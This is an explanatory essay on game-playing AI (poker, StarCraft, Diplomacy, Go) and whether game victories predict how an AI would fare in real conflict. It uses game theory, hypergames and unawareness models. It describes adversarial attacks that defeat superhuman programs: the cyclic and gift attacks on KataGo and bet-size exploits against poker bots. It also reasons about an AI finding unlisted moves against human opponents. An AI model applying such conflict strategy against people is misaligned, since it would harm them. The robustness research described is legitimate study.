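# Game-playing AI and adversaries who change the game in real conflict

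## Game-playing AI and the objection from real conflict

Game-playing AI is research that builds programs to play games, usually measuring them against the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers moved on to games with hidden cards, hidden armies and private negotiation, which look somewhat more like business, diplomacy or war. One objection to using wins in these games to forecast what AI could do against human opponents in a real conflict is that neither side can change a game's rules, whereas opponents in real conflicts invent moves, escalate, take the fight elsewhere, change their goals or refuse to take part.

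### What theorists mean by a game

Game theorists describe a game completely before anyone plays it. The description lists the players, the moves available to them and what they know at each decision, and everyone's payoff for each way the game can end. Chance, such as a deal of cards, counts as an extra player that moves with known probabilities. A *closed rule set* is a list of players, legal moves and winning conditions that no player can change during play. Its opposite is an *open action space*, where nobody can list in advance everything a participant might do.

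A closed rule set makes a strong guarantee possible. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random with probability one third will break even on average against anyone, including an opponent who knows the plan. This is an equilibrium strategy, meaning that no opponent can exploit it with any move the rules allow. Every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such a strategy. The average result a player can guarantee in such a game is called its value, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors. The guarantee holds only when the opponent is limited to the moves in the rules, which in this case are rock, paper and scissors.

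Someone also has to enforce the rules of a game, whereas in a war no referee has power over both sides. At a casino table, the dealer and the house enforce them. Computer games need hardly any policing because the program has commands only for legal moves. Military exercises have referees, whose rulings can decide the result, as in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

### Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy, 2017 to 2022

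Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet all their chips at once. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in that form. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that Libratus beat each of the four and won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2017) gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. Players bet in whole dollars and started every hand with $20,000, so losing one hand did not leave a player with less to bet in the next.

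With six players at the table, the equilibrium guarantee no longer applies. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program built without that guarantee. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That margin is real, but statistically much thinner than Libratus's. In a second format, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and the program came out ahead again. The rules allowed whole-dollar bets between $100 and $10,000. In the first format, the humans played under aliases and didn't know who else was playing, which would have made side deals hard to arrange.

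StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and see only what their own units can see. An early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, though critics called the matches unfair, as Scientific American reported. For a later version, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues capped the program at 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view like a human player's. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. It was still not as good as the very best players, as Rock Paper Shotgun noted in *We spoke to Google about their AI*. The games took place on four maps and one version of the software, against people who had opted in. The study did not measure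 how well AlphaStar would do against an opponent who played it repeatedly.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then give their orders simultaneously. Their promises are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), entered Meta's program Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with their 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. No player indicated in messages during play that they thought Cicero was a machine. Players could negotiate freely for five minutes each turn, but only orders moved pieces, and the possible orders, the map and the winning condition, control of a majority of the marked supply centers, were all fixed.

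Since 2022, much of the field has turned from programs built for one game to general-purpose language models that act through software tools. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions systems that play variants of Diplomacy at superhuman levels.

### The steps of the objection

The people who built these systems looked past the games. Brown and Sandholm listed negotiation, cybersecurity and military applications among the settings where hidden information matters, and called Libratus's techniques largely independent of poker. Vinyals and colleagues thought that general-purpose learning methods might have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems. The objection grants the wins and disputes what follows from them. In full it runs like this:

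1. Libratus, Pluribus, AlphaStar and Cicero won under closed rule sets that the players could not alter.
2. Winning under a closed rule set shows skill at choosing among listed moves in pursuit of a fixed goal.
3. In a real conflict the action space is open, and nobody enforces a list of moves on both sides.
4. An opponent who is losing the contest as it stands has good reason to turn it into a different one.
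5. Skill at choosing among listed moves does not show skill at coping with such a change, or at bringing one about.
6. Therefore the wins are poor evidence of how an AI system would fare in a real conflict.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, because skills do sometimes carry over to untested settings. The game research has evidence on both sides. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that humans learned to beat the StarCraft II program, and a similar one for the team game Dota 2, after gaining experience against them. The rules had not changed. A clearer example comes from a version of Diplomacy without any talk, where a program that had learned by playing against itself was superhuman with two players but poor with several humans at the board. Bakhtin and colleagues attributed this to habits that did not fit what human allies expected. An unwritten convention was therefore enough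 to undo the program's skill, even though it had a perfect model of the written rules.

Pluribus is evidence to the contrary. Its methods come with a guarantee only for two players, yet they beat professionals at six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this worked because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. That is plausible, but no one could have predicted from the two-player results alone how the methods would do in either game, and war differs from poker far more than six-player poker differs from two-player poker.

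### Five ways of changing a contest

A *new move*, or unlisted move, is an action that at least one side had not included in its picture of the contest. For example, if Libratus's four opponents had been playing for something they could not bear to lose, one of them might have got a friend to read the program's cards off the server. A surprising move is not necessarily new. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Libratus startled the poker world with overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, but the rules had always allowed them and any professional could have made them.

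The four could also have escalated by threatening the programmers. *Escalation* means using more violent methods (vertical escalation) or widening a conflict to new places, targets or participants (horizontal escalation). The players could instead have asked a gaming regulator to annul the match, moving the dispute to a *new arena* where skill at poker doesn't matter. Escalation and a change of arena can overlap, since a war that spreads to a neighboring country involves both. The important difference is whether the old fight continues, with more added to it, or one side has stopped caring about it.

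A *new meaning of victory* changes what counts as winning without changing what happens in the game. If the professionals mainly wanted to be famous for having lasted 20 days against a machine, they could lose every chip and still be satisfied. *Refusal* means that one side stops playing. If the professionals went home on the second day, the program would have nobody to beat. Refusal works when the other side's success depends on something that only the refusers can supply, such as their presence, labor or acknowledgment that they have lost.

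None of the five appears in the mathematical description of poker. That description includes folding a hand, but not leaving the building.

### A weaker claim and a stronger one

People who raise the objection often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is the conclusion above, that results in games are poor evidence about conflict. The stronger claim is that intelligence gives little advantage in open conflict, because an opponent can always change the contest until cleverness no longer matters.

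Game results can be poor evidence of how an AI system would perform in a real conflict without implying that it would perform badly. A fencer's medals are poor evidence of how she would do in a street fight, but speed and a sense of distance would still help her there. A match played by the rules also can't show how good a player would be at breaking them. Libratus could only check, bet, call, raise or fold, so the 120,000 hands it played don't show whether it, or a far more capable program, would be any good at finding other options. An AI system might do much worse in a real conflict than its game record suggests, or much better.

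The stronger claim requires a further premise. One possibility is that intelligence helps little in inventing unlisted moves, judging when to escalate, and noticing that an enemy has started to fight for something else. Another is that one of the five changes is nearly always available and nearly always enough to cancel the advantage. Poker results are not evidence for or against either premise. Testing them requires looking at how real contests have gone when one side changed the game, and at whether AI systems can make such changes themselves.

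### Lindsay's argument from institutions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a reason to expect that success in games will not carry over to war. He begins with the economics of decisions, which require data, a prediction, a judgment about which outcomes are worth having, and an action. On his account, machine learning automates prediction, filling in missing information from stored information. As prediction gets cheaper, data and judgment become more valuable, and both rest on institutions, the human-made rules that let people exchange things and settle disputes. For example, common standards keep data usable, and agreed procedures let an organization work out what it wants. Video games are an easy case because the goal is clear and there are millions of earlier games to learn from.

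War lacks these supports. Lindsay follows the realist school of international relations, which holds that war takes place under anarchy, with no government above the parties. Combatants bluff and break agreements, and they often do not know which variables matter, let alone the odds. Lindsay sees the outbreak of a war as a sign that at least one side has misread the situation, since parties who agreed about the balance of power and interests would make a deal to avoid the losses of fighting. Soldiers and politicians on the same side also dispute what the war is for, so judgment is unsettled too.

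Lindsay checks this against eight conditions for tasks that suit machine learning, set out by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a subject that does not change quickly. War fits nearly all of them poorly, though Lindsay thinks armies may tolerate error better than most. He also revives an argument from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defense program. Parnas argued that nobody can write fire-control software without making assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy may change some of those weapons' characteristics on the day of battle.

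Lindsay's claim is one of degree, since geography, shared infrastructure and custom constrain both sides even in a large war, and an army is itself an institution with doctrine and standard procedures. He expects automation to do better at more institutionalized tasks, so he is more hopeful about logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis than about robot armies. He acknowledges that armed drones and loitering munitions are already in use.

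Lindsay expects adversaries to respond by changing the contest. They will corrupt the data and push the conflict toward new regions, new classes of target, and new ways of harming civilians that the systems have not trained for. Some will avoid battle with automated forces and drag the war out. Lindsay sees war as a test of how much each side is willing to suffer. A side that sends machines reveals nothing about that, so its enemy will look for other ways to find out. He concedes that adaptation can come too late, citing Hernán Cortés's campaigns in Mesoamerica and the Battle of Omdurman, but he regards such lopsided contests as outliers that armies have strong incentives not to repeat.

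Lindsay's argument goes further than the weaker claim, which makes no forecast, because he predicts that military AI will disappoint. But it falls well short of the stronger claim, because it covers only systems that predict from stored data and leave judgment to people. He dismisses artificial general intelligence as science fiction. A system that could gather its own data in unfamiliar surroundings and work out for itself what the other side was now trying to achieve would depend much less on the institutions that war removes.

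## What an unlisted move does to a game

Lindsay expects adversaries to steer a war toward situations that automated systems have not trained for. Game theory makes that worry precise. The guarantee behind an equilibrium strategy comes from a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928 about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game can be written as a table, with one player's moves in the rows, the opponent's in the columns, and the first player's payoffs in the cells. The player picks a probability for each row, assuming that the opponent knows these probabilities and will answer with the column that gives the player the lowest expected payoff. Some choice of probabilities makes this worst-case payoff as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that an equally careful opponent can hold the player to exactly that amount, which is called the value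 of the game.

In the invented game below, an AI system chooses the row, its opponent chooses the column, and the numbers are the AI's payoffs. "Worst case" means the column in the table that is worst for the AI. At first, neither side has thought of X or Y.

| | L | R | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | +1 |

With only T, B, L and R in play, the AI can choose T half the time and B half the time. This mix averages 0, the value of the game, against either L or R. Then the opponent finds X, which gives the AI −1 when it plays T and −0.5 when it plays B, so the old mix averages −0.75 against X. The AI's calculations were correct, and a faster computer working on the same two-by-two table would have produced the same mix.

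Suppose the AI learns of X and plays T with probability p. It now earns 2p − 1 against L, 1 − 2p against R, and −0.5 − 0.5p against X. Lowering p from one half helps against X but hurts against L. Those two payoffs are equal at p = 0.2, where both are −0.6, and no other p has a better worst case. The AI should therefore play T one time in five, and it loses 0.6 a game instead of 0.75. Surprise accounted for only 0.15 of the original loss, and the other 0.6 remains even when the AI knows about X.

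To recover fully, the AI needs a new move of its own, such as Y, which scores 0 against L and R and +1 against X. Always playing Y guarantees the AI an average of at least 0, and the opponent can hold it to 0 by mixing L and R equally, so the game's value returns to its original 0. If the opponent has not noticed Y and keeps to its best mix from the previous stage, X four times in five and L otherwise, Y averages 0.8 a game. Y would have been useless in the original game, where the AI could already secure 0 without it, so an AI studying only that game would have had no reason to look for it.

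### Who gains from a longer list

In a zero-sum game, giving a player an extra option that both sides know about can't lower the game's value for that player. The player can ignore the option and keep the old mix of moves, so the best expected result they can guarantee is at least as good as before. By the same reasoning, a new option for the opponent can't raise the game's value for the AI. Players do have to judge a new option correctly to be sure of not losing by it, since an army that overrates a new weapon can lose by using it.

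An open action space therefore does not by itself favor either side. In the example, opening up the game lowered the AI's payoff by 0.75 or 0.6, left it unchanged, or raised it by 0.8, depending on which moves each side had found. This supports the weaker claim, since perfect play in the small game gave the AI no protection against X, but it does not support the stronger one.

### When an extra option hurts

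Few real conflicts are zero-sum. Even bitter enemies usually prefer a small war to one that ruins them both. In such conflicts an extra option can harm the side that has it, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one of his examples, Column moves first and Row answers. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

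| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Column plays I, Row's best answer is i, and Column gets 5. If Column plays II, Row answers ii, and Column gets only 2. Column therefore plays I, and Row gets 2. Without option i for Row, Column would be choosing between 1 and 2, so it would play II, and Row would get 5. Row therefore gets 3 points less when it has option i. Row could promise to ignore the option, as a player in a zero-sum game might, but Column would have no reason to believe the promise.

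Row can win back the 3 points by giving up option i or by attaching a penalty of more than 2 to using it. Schelling calls this a strategic move, an action that leads the other side to choose in your favor by changing what it expects you to do. It works only if the other side can see it and you can't easily undo it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also notes that the seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

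In poker, by contrast, a player gains nothing by letting an opponent know the next move, so a program that has learned to be unpredictable has learned the opposite of what Row needs. Schelling goes further and denies that intelligence, wealth or physical strength always helps in bargaining. A threat, for example, can't deter someone too dim to understand it. This gives the stronger claim some support, but only in certain situations. A clever bargainer may also see when being bound would help, and whether binding is possible depends largely on things other than cleverness, such as courts that enforce bets. Schelling's reasoning also applies to crises in which both sides risk a war neither wants.

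### Why nobody can list everything

One answer is to treat each such maneuver as a move in a larger game and solve that game instead. Schelling did this for the game above. When Row can first commit to i, commit to ii or do neither, the two-by-two table grows to twelve rows and eight columns. Eliminating inferior strategies one after another gives the same answer as before, with Row committed to ii. But the method soon becomes unmanageable. When Schelling started from a three-by-three game and gave each side one chance to commit, he got a table with more than 10¹⁰⁰ columns. Someone also has to think of each maneuver before it can go into the table.

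The statistician Leonard Savage faced the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of modern decision theory. In Savage's theory, a rational person has a complete list of the possible states of the world and knows what each available act would lead to in each state. Savage thought it absurd to expect anyone to plan a whole life this way. People instead reason about what he called small worlds, simplified pictures that leave out most distinctions. He could offer no general rule for choosing a picture that leaves out only what does not matter. The AI's first table was a small world, and it was adequate until the opponent found X.

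According to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), Dekel and coauthors showed in 1998 that standard models have no interesting way to represent a person who has not thought of some items on Savage's list. Marking those items is not enough, so theorists who wanted players with gaps in their lists had to give each player a separate picture of the game.

### Hypergames and the fall of France

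Peter Bennett proposed hypergame theory in 1977. A hypergame is a collection of games, one for each player, and each game contains the players, moves and preferences that its player believes exist. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors exists. Paper looks safe to that player because it can't lose to rock or paper, and the other player wins by playing scissors. The equilibrium strategy for the full game would have prevented this, but a player who knows of only two moves can't find it.

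Bennett and Dando applied the theory to the German defeat of France in 1940. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) lists the payoffs they used, with Germany's first. The payoffs are rankings, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counterattacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
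| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

In this reconstruction, the French high command saw only the four cells at the top left of the table, while the Germans saw all of it. In those four cells, attacking in the north is better for Germany whatever France does, and France's best answer is to reinforce the north, so the French choice was rational given what they saw. Had both sides seen the whole table, the equilibrium would still have been an attack in the north, worth 3 to Germany, because France could have met a thrust through the Ardennes with a counterattack. Like X and Y, the thrust and the counterattack cancel out when both sides know about them, but Germany got 5 because France had not considered the thrust.

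The Germans also had to know or guess where the French would go. A hypergame is first-level if no player suspects that the others see the game differently, and second-level if at least one does. Trencsenyi wrote a program that searches for beliefs under which each side's actual choice makes sense. For Germany it found only one solution, in which the Germans expected France to reinforce the north. This agrees with Bennett and Dando's suggestion that Germany had intelligence about the French plan.

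The French may have foreseen more than the model assumes. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a study of the campaign from Marine Corps University, blames the Allies for planning only against the most likely German attack and disregarding more dangerous ones. By that account, they seem to have considered an attack through the Ardennes and set it aside, rather than never having thought of it.

Players can also keep a mistaken picture of the game through a good deal of experience. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) explains that players with different pictures may each happen to do what the others expect, and then none of them has a reason to revise their picture.

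### Moves that come to light during play

Games with unawareness directly model how a player's view of the game changes once play begins, which hypergames do little to model. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts with a game between two players, A and B. A can go down, which ends the game with 1 point each, or across, which gives B a choice. If B then goes across, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If B goes down, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If A knows all of this, A goes across and B goes down, so both get more than 1 point. If A does not know that B can go down, A expects 0 from going across and goes down instead, for 1 point.

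B loses 2 points because A doesn't know about the move, so B would gain by telling A about it. In the zero-sum example, the AI's opponent had reason to keep X secret for as long as possible. Even if A knows all the moves, A should still take the 1 point if A thinks B is more likely than not to have overlooked the option of going down.

Halpern and Rêgo describe such situations with a set of games, one for reality and one for each picture of it that some player might hold. They treat a player who comes to see more moves as a different player from then on, because nobody can prepare for a change of view that they do not think possible. In their version of equilibrium, each of these players makes the best choice available in the game they believe they are playing. They proved that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium. This guarantee is much weaker than von Neumann's, because a choice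 that makes sense to the player can still lead to disaster.

Other theorists have modeled the same idea differently. Yossi Feinberg spells out what each player is aware of, what each is aware that the others are aware of, and so on. When a player is unaware of another participant, Feinberg's model assigns that participant a default action. Halpern and Rêgo object that it is unclear what the default should be, which matters for conflicts that newcomers may join. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use a family of game trees, ranging from poorer to richer descriptions. A player may be at a point in a rich tree while believing that a poorer tree is the whole game.

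Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, uses these trees to study repeated play. In his simplest example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, but she knows of only two of the agent's three possible actions. Based on those two, delegating is clearly better. The agent then takes the third action, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her 0. Next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls such a game self-destroying, because sensible play shows one player that her view of the game was incomplete. He distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds ones she had never conceived of.

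This limits what surprise can do, since the agent's trick works only once. But once may be enough in a war, where the loser may not get a second chance. In the matrix example, most of the damage from X also remained after the AI had learned about it.

### Unawareness and low probability

An unlisted move is different from one with a very small probability. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information. A player must have thought of a move to give it any probability, even zero. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) offers a way to tell the two cases apart. Suppose someone asks a general whether she has considered an attack through the forest. If she has already ruled it out, the question gives her no information, and her probability should stay at zero. If she has never thought of the forest, the same question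 reveals a gap in her list, and she may have to reconsider her whole plan.

The two conditions can nevertheless produce identical play. In the first table, before anyone has found Y, the AI might know about X but doubt that this opponent does. Moving one percentage point of probability from T to B lowers the AI's expected payoff by 0.02 against an opponent without X and raises it by 0.005 against an opponent with it. The shift therefore helps only if the AI thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the opponent has X. Below that, its best mix is still half and half, which is what an AI unaware of X would play.

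The doubtful AI can also watch for signs of X, raise its estimate as they appear, and switch to the better mix at the right moment. Most importantly, it can start looking for Y now. A flawless record against opponents who lacked X would not show whether an AI was doubtful or unaware.

### What to do about a list that may be incomplete

A player may suspect that something is missing from their model of the game without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a *virtual move*, a placeholder for whatever the opponent might do that the player can't name. The player guesses the payoffs that would follow it. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to chess programs, which search to a certain depth and then estimate how good the position is. Poker programs have a milder problem when an opponent bets an amount their strategy doesn't cover, because their model of the game already includes betting.

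How much a placeholder helps depends on how much the player can guess. Suppose the AI in the matrix game suspects that some damaging column exists but doesn't know whether T or B would fare worse against it, so it adds a placeholder column with a payoff of −0.7 in both rows. Playing each row half the time is still a best mix, because the choice of row doesn't change the result in that column. But the AI's estimate of the whole contest drops from 0 to −0.7. The suspicion therefore doesn't help the AI decide how to fight, but it is a reason to avoid the fight or settle it early. Halpern and Rêgo similarly argue that a side in a war may be more willing to make peace if it believes its enemy has some technology it can't imagine.

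Halpern and Rêgo note that a player who expects to learn of further moves may also put off a decision or actively look for those moves. This conflicts with Schelling's advice to commit, because a side that has burned its bridges to impress an enemy can't retreat when the enemy does something unforeseen, so commitment works best for a player who is confident that they know the whole game.

Players may never discover the missing moves through ordinary play. Schipper proves that players who keep choosing sensibly and adding whatever they discover to their lists can reach a game in which such play reveals nothing more. Their lists may still be incomplete or differ between players. To find the remaining moves, a player would sometimes have to try something that looks like a mistake.

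## How game-playing systems depend on their list of moves

Poker programs have long had to cope with moves that are missing from their model of the game, even though the rules of poker define every legal move. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). No computer can work through them all, so designers leave most of the legal bets out of the model, but opponents can still make those bets.

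### Poker with a shortened list of bets

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes three steps that many of the strongest programs followed at the time. The first, abstraction, replaces the game with a smaller one. Designers group similar hands together and limit bets to a few sizes. One common list had four moves: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in.

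The second step is to find an equilibrium strategy for the smaller game, usually by *counterfactual regret minimization*. The program plays against itself repeatedly. For each listed move in each situation, it keeps a running total, called the move's regret, of how much more it would have won by always choosing that move than by playing as it did. Situations that the cards and the opponent's choices make more likely count for more in the total. On the next pass, the program chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting the pot has a regret of 3, going all-in has a regret of 1, and the other moves have negative regrets, the program bets the pot three-quarters of the time and goes all-in the rest. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies over all the passes approaches an equilibrium. But a bet that is not on the list has no running total, so more computing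 doesn't produce a response to it.

The third step, translation, treats each such bet as a listed bet of similar size. Suppose the pot is $100 on the last round, each player has $1,000 left, and the program's list contains a check, a $100 bet and a $1,000 bet. An early rule compared bets by ratio, so $300 counted as $100, because it is three times $100 but less than a third of $1,000. A $20 bet also counted as $100. Calling half the time works well against a real $100 bet, because a bluffer then wins $100 as often as they lose $100. But an opponent who knows the rule can bluff with $20 instead. The program still calls half the time, so the bluff earns $40 on average. With an unbeatable hand, the same opponent bets $300 and averages $250, compared with $150 for a $100 bet. A person would soon learn to fold to $300 and call $20, but the program keeps responding to both as if they were $100.

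In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (2009), Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron measured how much a poker program could lose by translating bets this way. They built a crude bot that ignored its own cards. It first made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, which left much more in the pot than the program had recorded. It then made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in, and the program folded too often. With a big blind of $2, the bot won $27 a hand. The winner of the previous year's computer poker competition, which translated bets in the same way, had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 a hand.

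Schnizlein and colleagues then made the translation random, with closer bet sizes more likely to be chosen. The crude bot now lost $5.66 a hand. A subtler bot, which bet large with good hands and small with bad ones, still won, but its winnings fell from $5.42 a hand to $1.50.

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, later derived a better formula for the probabilities. If A and B are the nearest listed bets below and above a bet x, all as fractions of the pot, the program treats x as A with probability (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)). For example, if the nearest listed bets are a check (0) and 0.25 of the pot, the program treats a bet of 0.2 of the pot as a check one time in six.

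Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program that Ganzfried helped to build, used this formula against four professionals in 2015. In one hand it folded after putting in about half its chips. It needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against its opponent's hand. Translation had treated an earlier raise as smaller than it was, so Claudico was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000 chips, when it had put in almost 10,000. The professionals won the match by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. One of them, Doug Polk, considered this kind of error Claudico's biggest weakness.

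Games between programs had not shown how serious the problem was. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) estimated how much leading programs would lose to an opponent built to exploit them. Programs that grouped hands together would lose more than three big blinds a hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only three quarters of a big blind. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes these results to translation.

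### Solving the new situation during play

In the first two of a hand's four betting rounds, Libratus normally rounded an unlisted bet to a nearby listed size. From the third round on, it generally computed a separate response to each unlisted bet. If an opponent bet $101 and the list had only $100, Libratus could build and solve a small game starting just after the $101 bet. Brown and Sandholm report that this approach did far better than the best translation method.

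The best reply depends on what the opponent gave up to reach this point, so the program can't solve the rest of the hand in isolation. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it shows heads and losing $0.50 if it shows tails, or bet $1 that the second player will guess wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two sale values are switched, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game hasn't changed. The program therefore has to estimate what the opponent could have earned by acting differently, and include that as an option for the opponent when it solves the rest of the hand.

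Shortened lists remained in use. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) points out that Libratus still used one inside its search. A later method, *RL-CFR* (2024), learns which bet sizes to list in each situation. It won by 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a method that picks the best of three fixed lists, and it ran in a third of the time.

All of this works because the rules of poker specify exactly what a $101 bet does, so the program can build the game that follows even if it has never encountered that bet. If one of the professionals had got a friend to read Libratus's cards off the server, Libratus could not have used the rules to work out what game it was now playing.

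### What self-play leaves untested

The leading programs for Go and StarCraft learn largely by self-play. A program plays against copies of itself and adjusts its neural network to favor the choices that led to wins. The network evaluates a new position using what it learned from earlier ones. If the copies never play into a certain kind of position, no result corrects the network's evaluation of it, even though the position is legal and the program could reach it.

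StarCraft II has units that are invisible unless the opponent has a detector. If every copy of a program stops using these units early in training, detectors are no longer useful, the program stops building them, and the first opponent to send invisible units may win easily. To reduce this risk, Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar first on records of human games and then in a league. The league kept old versions as opponents and included exploiters, programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. This tests many more situations, but only those that the human records or the league produce.

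### The attacks on KataGo

The best evidence of such gaps comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal workings. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from the attacker's own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It found what Go players now call the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger in time.

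The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits, or steps of search, per move, though KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits. A stronger attacker could beat it even at ten million visits. Yet the original attacker is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

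Every move in these games was legal, so the attacks are evidence about robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual situations when the rules stay the same. They are only indirect evidence about opponents who change the rules. A new kind of move might defeat a superhuman player, as a strange ring of stones did, but nobody tested that here. The attacks support the weaker claim, since KataGo's record against strong players did not reveal the problem. They give little support to the stronger claim, because another machine found this attack and the human expert learned it afterward.

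*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions to its training. The researchers tried nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

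| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 91% | 512 |
| The same program | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with further such training, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
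| The same program | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

With the defenses, KataGo became almost immune to the attacks it had trained on, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits. But new attacks often took little computing. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, took 6% as much computing as KataGo's training. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks.

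The vision transformer also failed, which rules out KataGo's type of network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the program does gives it little incentive to explore, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or against a varied population of opponents like the one used to train AlphaStar.

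Finding attacks was the bottleneck in the nine-round experiment, taking 18 times as much computing as defending. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that needs no training to find situations that defeat a program. The paper still cites the original attack, which won over 97% of its games, as evidence that game-playing programs are fragile. However, that figure applies to the 2022 network, and how a 2026 version of KataGo would do against a newly trained attacker seems to be an open question.

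### General game playing

In general game playing, a program receives the written rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without its makers redesigning it. *Regular Games* (2025) traces the idea to 1968, though it became an established field with an annual competition that ran from 2005 to 2016. The competition used the Game Description Language, in which logical statements give the starting position, the conditions that make a move legal, and the effects of each move. Anything the statements do not imply counts as false, so a move is legal only if they imply that it is.

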